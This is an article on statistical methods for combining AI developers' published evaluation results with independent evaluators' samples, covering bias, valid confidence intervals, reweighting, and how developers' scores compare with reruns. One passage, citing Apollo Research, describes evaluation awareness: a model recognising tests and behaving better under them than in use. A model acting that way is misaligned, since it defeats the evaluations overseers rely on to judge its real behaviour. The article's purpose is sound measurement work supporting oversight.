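# Combining AI developers' evaluation results with independent samples: estimators and valid confidence intervals

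## Two sources of evidence about one model

AI developers publish test results with their models, such as how often a model solved test problems or complied with dangerous requests. Outside evaluators, including nonprofits, government institutes and university groups, sometimes test the same model themselves. They usually do many fewer runs than the developer, but they use a procedure the developer did not control. Combining the two sets of results can give a more precise estimate than the outside sample alone, and statisticians in survey sampling, econometrics and clinical trials have studied such combinations for decades.

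The larger source may be biased, and a weighted average of the two would then include part of that bias. An analyst can test whether the two estimates agree and average them only if they do, but ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable after such a test. Statisticians have developed wider intervals that account for the test, and study designs that avoid the problem.

### The target rate

The quantity to estimate is the target rate θ, which is how often a given model version shows a given behaviour on a given population of prompts. Defining it requires specifying an exact checkpoint (one saved state of the model), the population of prompts, the settings (system instructions, sampling temperature, tools, safeguards and number of attempts) and a rule for grading each answer as harmful or harmless. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer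 once and a refusal the next time. Each prompt x therefore has its own probability p(x) of a harmful answer, and θ is the average of p(x) over the population, weighted by how common each prompt is.

Published results rarely specify all of this. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 reported results on 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. Labels also mislead, since "GPT-4" may mean any of several dated versions, and two scores on one benchmark may come from different subtasks or scoring rules. When a second model does the grading, that model is also part of the definition. The reporting checklist in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) includes the judge's exact version, prompt and configuration, and how the researchers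 sampled the items.

### Standard errors, intervals and coverage

In an invented example, a chat model can be released only if its harmful-answer rate is below 9% on a certain population of risky requests. An outside evaluator draws 400 requests at random from that population, gives each to the model once, and finds 40 harmful answers. This is the independent sample, A. The developer-reported result, D, is 320 harmful answers in 4,000 runs.

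| | Runs | Harmful | Rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sample (A) | 400 | 40 | 10% | 1.5 points | 7.1% to 12.9% |
| Developer-reported result (D) | 4,000 | 320 | 8% | 0.43 points | 7.2% to 8.8% |

If the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times, with 400 fresh requests each time, the estimates would scatter. The standard error is the standard deviation of that scatter, and its square is the variance. For a share p in n independent runs,

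standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The evaluator's standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points (σ_A). The developer's is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 4,000) = 0.0043, or 0.43 points (σ_D). Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

With enough runs, the scatter follows the bell-shaped normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The usual 95% interval is therefore the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the evaluator, this gives the independent-only interval, 7.1% to 12.9%. The 95% describes the procedure, not this one interval. θ is fixed, the interval varies from study to study, and its coverage is the share of repeated studies in which it contains θ. A valid 95% interval has coverage of at least 95%, however large the bias in the developer's figure.

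Researchers often check coverage by choosing a true value, simulating thousands of datasets from it and counting how often the interval contains that value. Coverage alone is not enough, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true value. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) makes this point and adds the interval score, which penalises both width and missed coverage.

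The two sources lead to different conclusions under the release rule. The developer's interval lies wholly below 9%, but the evaluator's extends well above it, so the independent sample alone cannot show that the model passes. Even if the evaluator had observed exactly 8%, it would have needed about 2,800 runs to bring the upper end of its interval down to 9%. This is why borrowing the developer's 4,000 runs is attractive.

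### Bias and mean squared error

Bias is the difference between a procedure's average estimate and the true value. The independent sample gives an unbiased estimate if it is a random draw from the right population, tests the right checkpoint and uses the agreed grading rule. The developer's procedure may be biased, and we call this the reporting bias, Δ, whether or not anyone intended it.

The standard error does not measure bias. Suppose the true rate is 9% and the developer's procedure averages 8%, so Δ is −1 point. The developer's 95% interval then contains the true rate in about 36% of repeated studies. With 40,000 runs instead of 4,000, the interval would shrink to about a third of its width and almost never contain the true rate.

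Mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, equals the squared bias plus the variance. For the independent sample it is 1.5² = 2.25 squared points. For the developer's figure, with bias Δ, it is Δ² + 0.43², or about Δ² + 0.18. The two are equal when Δ is about 1.4 points in either direction. If the bias is smaller than that, the developer's figure has the lower mean squared error, even though its interval may have poor coverage. Much of the disagreement over combining data comes from the fact that a biased estimate can be close to the truth on average and still have an unreliable interval.

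### How an honest figure misses the target

A gap of 2 points, like the one between 8% and 10%, can arise in several ordinary ways.

The developer may have tested an earlier checkpoint, for instance one from a few weeks before release, and then trained the model further. The mix of prompts in the test set may also differ from the mix in the population. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 16% of long, multi-step requests and 4% of short ones. The same model then has a rate of 10% on a population with equal shares of each, and 8% on a test set where only one request in three is long.

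Grading can produce the same gap. If the true rate is 10% and the developer's automatic grader misses one in five harmful answers but flags no harmless ones, the reported rate is 8%.

The number of attempts per question affects the measured rate of harmful answers much more than it appears to. If each of three independent attempts has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, a prompt has a 27% chance of producing at least one harmful answer but a 2.8% chance of producing a majority of them. Either figure could be reported as "the harmful-answer rate".

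Developers also choose which runs to report. A team might run an evaluation five times while it fixes bugs in the test software, then publish the run with the lowest rate. Even if the bugs made no difference, the lowest of five results with a standard error of 0.43 points is on average about half a point below the true rate. Discarding runs that crashed or timed out also biases the reported rate if harmful behaviour is more or less common in those runs.

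Outsiders often cannot tell which of these is at work. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes rerunning published tests and investigating differences of more than 5%, which it finds fairly common because authors leave out details such as temperature or the exact endpoint. In Reuel and colleagues' paired comparison of developers' and third parties' reports, developers had filled in 0.0% of the minimal reproducibility fields and third parties 16.6%. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) stresses that developers also have an interest in good results. Even a rigorous evaluation can mislead if someone reports it selectively. A Δ of −2 points has the same statistical effect whether the grader was careless or deliberately skewed the result.

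Comparing a developer's results with an independent sample cannot reveal an error that both share. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the limits of outside testing. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, both estimates of how often it behaves badly may be too low by a similar amount and still agree.

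### Known and unknown sampling designs

Survey statisticians call this pair of sources a probability sample and a non-probability sample. Every unit in the population has a known chance of inclusion in a probability sample, whereas the selection mechanism of a non-probability sample is unknown. Gao and Yang (2023), in *Pretest estimation in combining probability and non-probability samples*, give web survey panels and mobile sensor data as examples of the latter, which are cheap and large but may be badly unrepresentative.

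If each unit's chance of inclusion is known, the analyst can correct for unequal sampling without any theory of the outcome by weighting each unit by one over that chance. For example, if an evaluator draws rare agentic tasks (tasks in which the model acts through software tools) at ten times the rate of ordinary chat requests, each agentic result counts a tenth as much as a chat result, and the estimate still centres on θ.

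Nobody can compute such weights for a developer's test set as it stands. Gao and Yang explain that a non-probability sample is safe to use only if every kind of unit had some chance of being included and, among units that look alike on the recorded characteristics, selection is unrelated to the outcome. A developer's test set with no multi-turn conversations violates the first condition. A set that the safety team assembled from prompts that earlier models failed on probably violates the second, even after adjustment for topic. Gao and Yang treat these conditions as an ideal to test before pooling.

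Their framework is an imperfect match for AI evaluation. It assumes that both samples contain individual records with the outcome and background characteristics, whereas developers commonly publish only a score with the names of the model and benchmark. The methods were also built for other purposes. Pretesting has a long history in econometrics and medicine, and the version for two samples of this kind comes from surveys. A single search of preprints found no AI evaluation paper that applies test-and-pool to developers' reports, but it could easily have missed one. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It proposes that an independent evaluator rerun 2% of submitted results and flag any rerun that falls outside the reported confidence interval. A flag starts a dispute procedure, which does not produce a combined estimate.

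### Why the outside sample is small, and who can draw one

Often there is no outside sample. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs had results from only one party. One reason is money, since every run requires computing time and difficult answers may need expert graders. The other is limited access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that most third-party assessments relied on public information and public products, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of anything deeper. Apollo Research points out that outside testers also often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Readers rarely learn how tight these limits were. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they described each aspect of the work, and the average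 for access and resources was 0.35.

Independent evaluators gained more access to AI developers in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models. Six METR staff now work with company hardware and internal tools and can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio in the lowest, where evaluators need approval to publish. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The terms are modest. Apollo Research's *A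 Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) call the assessors' scope very narrow. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

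Governments are a second possible supplier, though an uncertain one in the United States. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that the federal centre for testing AI models, recently renamed CAISSI, has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research, and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has started a programme that tests models on data the developers cannot see.

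Not all of this work will produce an independent sample in the statistical sense. Transluce's review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, for example, could reveal a good deal about Δ without yielding a second estimate of θ. And if a company must approve publication, it can withhold an unwelcome rate, so the outside figures that are published also suffer from selective reporting. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum therefore asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment contingent on their findings.

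### Fixed benchmarks, repeated runs and rare failures

A correct count can still be given the wrong standard error if it is unclear which quantity is being estimated. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication known as AI 800-3, distinguish two quantities that often share one name. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Uncertainty about benchmark accuracy comes only from randomness in the model's answers. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because it also depends on which questions happened to be included in the set. NIST's *New Report* notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The target rate θ in the invented case is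 a generalized rate, because the rule concerns a population of requests.

The same distinction explains why repeated runs on one prompt are not independent. Some prompts nearly always draw a harmful answer and others nearly never do, so the tenth run on a prompt adds little to the first nine. How much it adds depends on the task. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on a pair of reasoning tasks. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent from run to run but varied a lot between questions. On questions about formal fallacies, the pattern was reversed.

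To see the size of the effect, suppose the developer's 4,000 runs were really 400 prompts with ten runs each, and suppose that half of the total variance lies between prompts. Write ρ for that half, m for the ten runs and k for the 400 prompts. The variance of the estimated rate for the wider population is then

p(1 − p) × [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/m ] / k,

which gives a standard error of 1.0 point, more than twice the 0.43 from the simple formula. For the rate on those 400 prompts alone, the ρ inside the bracket drops out and the standard error is 0.30 points. One dataset thus has two defensible standard errors, and 0.43 is neither. In the invented case both parties ran each prompt once, so the simple formula holds.

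The normal approximation is unreliable when failures are very rare. An evaluator who sees no harmful answers in 400 runs gets a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. If the true rate were 0.5%, this would happen in about 13% of studies, and the nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 86% of the time. An exact interval, based on the binomial distribution (the distribution of a count of failures in independent runs), runs from 0% to 0.92% for the same data. With 40 failures in 400 runs, the approximation causes little error. It gives an interval of 7.1% to 12.9%, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that behaves better for small rates, is 7.4% to 13.3%, and both contain the 9% limit.

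## Averaging the two results

The simplest way to borrow the developer's 4,000 runs is to take a weighted average of the two rates. Write a for the evaluator's estimate (10%) and d for the developer's (8%). If d gets the weight w and a gets the rest, the average is

(1 − w)a + wd = a + w(d − a).

In the second form, the analyst starts from the evaluator's estimate and moves it a fraction w of the way towards the developer's.

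### The precision-weighted estimator

Assume for now that the reporting bias is zero and that the two sources are independent. Both estimates then centre on θ, so every choice of w gives an unbiased average, and the best choice is the one with the smallest variance. The variance of the average is

(1 − w)²σ_A² + w²σ_D².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_D²), or r/(1 + r) in terms of the variance ratio r = σ_A²/σ_D². The variance is then σ_A²/(1 + r). The weighted average with this w is called the precision-weighted estimator. If the bias is zero, it has the smallest variance of any unbiased weighted average, and it is also the maximum likelihood estimate, as Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026) point out in *Introducing the b-value*.

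In the example, r is 2.25/0.184, or about 12.2, so the developer's weight is 0.92. The combined estimate is 10 − 0.92 × 2 = 8.15%, with a standard error of 1.5/√13.2 = 0.41 points. Its 95% interval runs from 7.34% to 8.96%, so it narrowly meets the 9% rule. It is a little over a quarter as wide as the independent-only interval. Nearly all of the precision comes from the developer's result, which has a standard error of 0.43 points on its own.

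Adding the counts gives almost the same answer. There were 360 harmful answers in 4,400 runs, or 8.18%, with a standard error of 0.41 percentage points and an interval from 7.4% to 9.0%. The answers differ slightly because the precision weights use each source's observed rate to estimate its variance, so a source that happens to show fewer harmful answers appears more precise and gets slightly too much weight. If a developer saw no harmful answers, its result would have an estimated standard error of zero and would get all the weight. Adding the counts avoids this problem, but it is correct only if every run in both sources is an independent draw.

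### If the developer's standard error is too small

The weight depends on σ_D, which an outsider often cannot check. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared simple standard errors with ones that account for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, about three times as much. On another reading test it added only 10%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, addresses one common cause of understated errors by resampling whole questions, so that repeated answers to one question do not count as separate evidence.

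Suppose the developer's true standard error is 0.86 points, twice the reported figure. The correct weight would then be 0.75 instead of 0.92. Using the wrong weight raises the standard error of the combined estimate only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.80. But an analyst who trusts the reported figure will state a standard error of 0.41, about half the true one, and the resulting 95% interval will contain the true rate in only about 69% of studies, even with no bias.

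### How much bias the average can tolerate

Now let the developer's procedure be biased by Δ. The average passes on the fraction w of that bias, so it centres on θ + wΔ. Its variance does not change. Its mean squared error is therefore

w²Δ² + σ_A²/(1 + r).

To compare this with the independent sample, let V = σ_A² + σ_D², the variance of the difference between the two estimates. Since w = σ_A²/V, the variance of the average, σ_A²/(1 + r), can also take the form σ_A² − w²V. The mean squared error is then

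σ_A² − w²(V − Δ²).

The independent sample alone has a mean squared error of σ_A². The average has a lower one exactly when Δ² is less than V, that is, when the absolute bias is below the standard deviation of the difference between the two estimates. In the example, the absolute bias must be below √(2.25 + 0.18) = 1.56 points.

The table gives the average's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) and the coverage of its ordinary 95% interval. The independent sample alone has a typical error of 1.50 points and coverage of about 95%, whatever the bias.

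| Reporting bias, in either direction | Typical error of the average | Coverage of its 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 points | 95% |
| 0.5 points | 0.62 points | 80% |
| 1 point | 1.01 points | 39% |
| 1.56 points | 1.50 points | 6% |
| 2 points | 1.89 points | under 1% |
| 4 points | 3.72 points | practically 0% |

With a bias of 1 point, the average is typically a third closer to the true value than the independent estimate is, but the average's confidence interval does not contain the true value in six out of ten studies.

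Past the break-even point, the error grows without limit, because the weight stays at 0.92 however far apart the two estimates are. For this reason, Lin and colleagues advise against using the precision-weighted estimator in practice. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2023) makes the same objection to weights that ignore bias.

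More developer data can make the average less accurate. With 40,000 developer runs instead of 4,000, the weight on the developer's result rises to 0.99 and the break-even point falls slightly, to 1.51 points. If the bias is 2 points, the typical error of the average rises from 1.89 to 1.99, because the average now includes nearly all of the bias. Differentiating the mean squared error shows that extra developer runs make the average worse once the absolute bias exceeds √(V/2), here about 1.1 points.

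If the analyst knew the size of the bias but not its direction, a smaller weight would be better. Oberst and colleagues give the optimal weight for independent sources as σ_A² / (Δ² + σ_A² + σ_D²). For a bias of 2 points, the weight is 0.35 and the typical error falls to 1.21 points. Even a source with a substantial bias can therefore improve the estimate.

Δ is unknown, and the data give only an imprecise estimate of it. The natural estimate is the observed gap, d − a. Oberst and colleagues note that, for independent sources, this gap is at least as noisy as the evaluator's estimate of θ. In the example, the gap is −2 points with a standard deviation of 1.56, so a 95% interval for the bias runs from about −5.1 to +1.1 points. That range includes zero, where averaging is ideal, and biases large enough to make the average badly wrong. No method of combining the two sources is more accurate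 than the independent sample at every level of bias, so an analyst who averages is relying on the bias being small. One common response is to test first whether the sources agree. The analyst can also reduce the bias before averaging, if the developer has released enough detail.

### Reweighting the developer's prompts

The easiest bias to correct is one caused by the mix of prompts. Take again the model with a 16% rate on long requests and a 4% rate on short ones, and suppose that the developer releases its results prompt by prompt:

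| | Runs | Harmful | Rate | Share of developer's set | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long requests | 1,333 | 213 | 16% | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Short requests | 2,667 | 107 | 4% | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| All | 4,000 | 320 | 8% | | |

The overall rate is the sum of the category rates, each multiplied by the category's share. With the target's shares, the developer's figure becomes ½ × 16% + ½ × 4% = 10%. This is the same as counting each long request 1.5 times and each short one 0.75 times. The standard error rises from 0.43 to 0.54 points because the estimate gives more weight to long requests, the smaller and more variable category.

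Averaging the adjusted 10.0% with the evaluator's 10% gives 10.0%, with a standard error of 0.50 percentage points and an interval from 9.0% to 11.0%. Almost all of that interval is above the limit, so the adjusted average does not support release, although the unadjusted average did.

Survey statisticians call this method post-stratification, and some AI evaluations already use it. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites benchmark prompts in different writing styles, but some prompts fail to produce usable rewrites. To keep the remaining prompts from skewing the results, it groups prompts by difficulty, measured as the average score across all tested models, and weights each group by its share of the original benchmark. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes publishing scores reweighted to a few standard deployment settings. That requires task-level scores and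 data on how often each kind of task occurs in use, which outsiders rarely have.

Reweighting cannot make up for request types missing from the developer's data, and it works badly for types with few examples. If only 40 of the developer's 4,000 test requests were long, each would have to count 50 times, and the standard error of the adjusted figure would be about 2.9 points, nearly twice the evaluator's.

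### The doubly robust adjustment

With two categories, the analyst can just count, but with many recorded features (topic, language, length, number of turns, tool use), most combinations contain few or no prompts, so the analyst needs a model. An outcome model predicts the probability of a harmful answer from the features. A selection model estimates the probability that each kind of prompt entered the developer's set, and the analyst weights each run by the inverse of that probability. Either approach fails if its model is wrong.

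Gao and Yang use a form that combines them, following Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*. For a rate, it has two parts:

adjusted rate = average prediction over the target population + weighted average of the prediction errors in the developer's runs.

The outcome model supplies the predictions, and the selection model supplies the weights on their errors, where an error is the actual result (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) minus the prediction. If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero for every kind of prompt, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the selection model is right, the weighted errors measure how far the predictions are off across the target population, and adding this correction to the predictions removes the bias.

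In the two-category case, suppose an analyst leaves length out of one or both models. An outcome model without length predicts 8% for every request, so its errors average +8 points on long requests and −4 on short ones. The weighted average error is ½ × 8 − ½ × 4 = +2 points with correct weights, but ⅓ × 8 − ⅔ × 4 = 0 with equal weights.

| Which model includes length | Average prediction | Correction | Adjusted rate |
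|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Outcome model only | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Selection model only | 8% | +2 points | 10% |
| Neither | 8% | 0 | 8% |

This formula depends on the target population only through the features of its prompts. An evaluator can therefore estimate the first part from a random sample of requests without running the model on them or grading any answers. Classifying 10,000 requests by length takes much less work than testing the model on them.

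### What the adjustment assumes

Both methods need Gao and Yang's condition that, among prompts with the same recorded features, the developer's runs behave like runs from the target population. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives reweighted and doubly robust formulas for a language model's loss from the same assumption. The assumption usually fails because of the problem in the paper's title, where a feature that affects the outcome is missing from the records. If the developer's long requests mostly have three steps and the target's have ten, recording both only as "long" hides the difference. A doubly robust formula protects against a mistake in one of two models that use the recorded features, but not against a feature missing from both.

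Reweighting also doesn't correct biases unrelated to the prompts, such as those from an older checkpoint, a different number of attempts or selective reporting, which will affect every category. Suppose the true rates are 20% and 5%, and the developer's grader misses one harmful answer in five. The developer would then report the same 16% and 4%, and reweighting would still give 10%, although the true rate is 12.5%. The analyst would need to correct the grader's errors separately, perhaps by category. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lets an automatic judge's error rates vary by category before adding the categories up.

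Gao and Yang simulated drawing an independent sample of about 600 and a non-probability sample of about 5,000 from an artificial population, 2,000 times. An unrecorded variable affected the outcome, and they varied how strongly it also affected selection into the larger sample. When it had no effect on selection, the raw mean of the larger sample still had about eight times the mean squared error of the independent sample, because recorded features also affected selection. Adjusting for those features and then averaging the two results cut the error to about 40% of the independent sample's, and the ordinary confidence interval had 95.9% coverage. With a slight effect on selection, the error was 78% of the independent sample's, but coverage dropped to 85.1%. With a strong effect, the error was about 70 times the independent sample's, and the interval never contained the true value.

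There is less evidence from AI evaluation itself. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies a doubly robust correction to ratings from language models that imitate human raters. On three datasets, its 95% intervals were valid when those ratings were good and the shift in recorded features was moderate. The experiments used 40 trials per setting, too few to reliably distinguish 95% coverage from 90%.

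### When the two results are correlated

The formulas so far treat a and d as independent. With the doubly robust adjustment, they are correlated if the target mix also comes from the evaluator's sample, because an unusually high share of long requests among the 400 would raise both estimates. The effect is small in the two-category case, where the correlation is about 0.1. Allowing for this correlation and for uncertainty about the mix widens the combined interval from 9.0–11.0% to 8.8–11.1%.

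The two results are much more strongly correlated when both parties use the same benchmark questions. If those questions happen to be riskier than the population they represent, both rates will be too high. This matters only if θ describes a wider population of questions, because on a fixed set the two parties' results vary independently. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers the fixed-set view appropriate only when those particular questions are the goal, as in a driving test with published questions.

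When the target is a wider population of prompts, Miller's analysis of two models on shared questions also applies to one model tested twice. The covariance of the two results is the variance of p(x) between prompts, divided by the number of prompts. In the earlier case, the developer ran 400 prompts ten times each and half of the total variance lay between prompts. If the evaluator ran the same 400 once each, and the variance of a single run is 0.09 for both, then the evaluator's variance is 2.25 squared points, the developer's is 1.24 and the covariance is 1.125, which gives a correlation ρ of 0.67. An analyst who ignored this correlation would report a standard error of 0.89 points for the average, but the true standard error is 1.15 points.

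Lin and colleagues remove the correlation by replacing the developer's estimate with a new one. Let k = ρσ_D/σ_A, which is the covariance divided by the evaluator's variance. The new estimate is

d′ = (d − ka) / (1 − k).

Subtracting ka removes the part of d that moves with a. Dividing by 1 − k makes the result centre on θ again if there is no bias. The analyst can then use the earlier formulas with a and d′, provided that the bias and variance are rescaled too:

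Δ′ = Δ / (1 − k) and σ_D′² = (1 − ρ²)σ_D² / (1 − k)².

Here k is 0.5, so d′ = 2d − a = 6%, with a standard error of 1.64 points. The new variance ratio is 0.83 and the weight on d′ is 0.45, which gives a combined estimate of 8.18%. This equals the rate from adding the counts, as expected, because the two parties together ran each prompt 11 times. But the standard error is now 1.11 points instead of 0.41, and the interval, from 6.0% to 10.4%, no longer meets the 9% rule. A 1-point bias in d also becomes a 2-point bias in d′, so an analyst who assumes a limit on the bias in d must double that limit for d′.

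To find k, the analyst needs each party's scores on individual questions, or enough repeated runs to separate the variance between prompts from the randomness of the answers. An evaluator who hasn't yet chosen prompts can avoid the problem by drawing new ones. With 400 new prompts, the same number of runs would give a combined standard error of 0.89 points. Shared prompts are better for checking the developer's figure, because differences between prompts cancel when the analyst subtracts one result from the other. In this example, the gap between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 1.11 points with shared prompts and 1.87 with new ones.

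## How closely developers' figures and independent reruns agree

In the invented example, averaging improves on the independent sample only if the developer's bias is below about 1.6 points in either direction. Comparisons of real developers' figures with independent reruns give some idea of whether a bias that small is plausible. The results were within 3 points of each other when both sides gave the same multiple-choice questions to well-known released models, but 8 to more than 30 points apart in cases where the model version, the surrounding software or the computing budget differed.

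### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

The most systematic evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently. It compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. For each developer it tracks, Epoch chose the best-performing model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had also tested itself, and took the reported score from the developer's papers, blog posts or documentation. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third-party evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

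For each model, Epoch divided the gap by the standard error of its own rerun to get z. The gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

| Model | Reported | Rerun | Gap | Standard error of rerun | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
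| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

No gap is close to significant. Epoch concludes that most developers' scores align closely with its own and that systematic over-estimation is probably rare.

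### What the comparison could have detected

These tests are weak evidence of agreement because they can easily miss a gap of several points. A test of this kind has an 80% chance of finding a gap only if the true gap is at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. With Epoch's standard errors, that is 5.6 points for Grok 4 and 9.0 points for Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. If a developer had inflated a score by 3 points and the rerun had a standard error of 2.7, the test would have missed it about four times out of five. For Llama 4 Maverick, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −2.7 to +8.3 points. An analyst who tests for agreement before pooling two sources can miss gaps in the same way.

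Six of the eight reported scores are higher than the rerun scores. If a reported score were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six would be higher about 14% of the time. On average, the reported scores are 0.7 points higher, or 1.1 points higher without Mistral, whose figure did not come from the developer.

Two flaws in the test affect how uncertain these averages are, and they work in opposite directions. Epoch treated each reported score as exact and ignored its sampling error, which makes the test too likely to find a difference. Epoch's standard errors also include variation between questions, which cancels out of the gap because both sides used the same 198 questions. Including it makes the test less likely to find a difference than it should be. The second flaw seems to matter more. If the standard errors matched the noise in the gaps, the eight squared z values would add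 up to about 8, and a total as low as the actual 3.0 would occur only about 7% of the time.

An alternative is to estimate the uncertainty from how much the gaps vary between models.

| | Average gap | 95% interval, from Epoch's standard errors | 95% interval, from the spread of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | +0.7 | −1.2 to +2.5 | −0.7 to +2.0 |
| Without Mistral | +1.1 | −0.9 to +3.1 | +0.2 to +2.1 |

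The second method shows that the seven scores developers published themselves are slightly but significantly higher than the reruns. There is a good reason to leave Mistral out, but the result is fragile because it depends on one model out of eight. Based on all four intervals, average inflation of much more than 3 points is unlikely for these models. The intervals cannot show whether a particular developer inflated its score, or distinguish inflation from an honest difference in prompts.

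Results for each question would allow a much more sensitive test. Suppose a model answers 85% correctly, half of the variance lies between questions, and the developer and the independent evaluator each run the whole set eight times. The gap between their scores would then have a standard error of 0.9 points, and the test would detect a true gap of 2.5 points 80% of the time.

It is also unclear how to apply a gap measured at accuracies near 80% to a harmful-answer rate near 10%. One option is to compare error rates: the seven developers reported on average about 5% fewer wrong answers than Epoch found, and 5% of a 10% rate would be half a percentage point. That gap is easily small enough for averaging to work, but Epoch's data don't show that developers' safety results behave like their science scores.

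Caution is also warranted because newer models have little room to differ on GPQA, which Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls clearly saturated, and because the gap can change from one rerun to another. A user on Google's developer forum reported in *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results* that two Gemini models scored 3 to 4 points below Google's figures, both in the user's own test and on the site Artificial Analysis.

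A rerun on public questions cannot detect memorised answers, because memorisation raises both the developer's score and the rerun's. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, looked for this problem in coding tests by pairing benchmark tasks with similar bug fixes from the same software projects. GPT-4.1 named a correct file among its first three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to +23 points, so even this purpose-built study, with 100 pairs, could not show whether memorisation had raised the benchmark score.

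### Documented cases of larger gaps

The best-known disagreements are much larger. They illustrate what can go wrong, but because they attracted attention for their size, they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

| Model and test | Announced result | Comparison result | Main difference | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath | over 25% | about 10% | Model version, computing budget, software, problem set | Partly |
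| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 76% and 88% | 41% and 53% | Model version, computing budget | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick, LMArena | 2nd place | 32nd place | Model version | Yes |
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 76.3% | 68% | Software around the model | Partly |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.99% | 63% | Software around the model | Yes |

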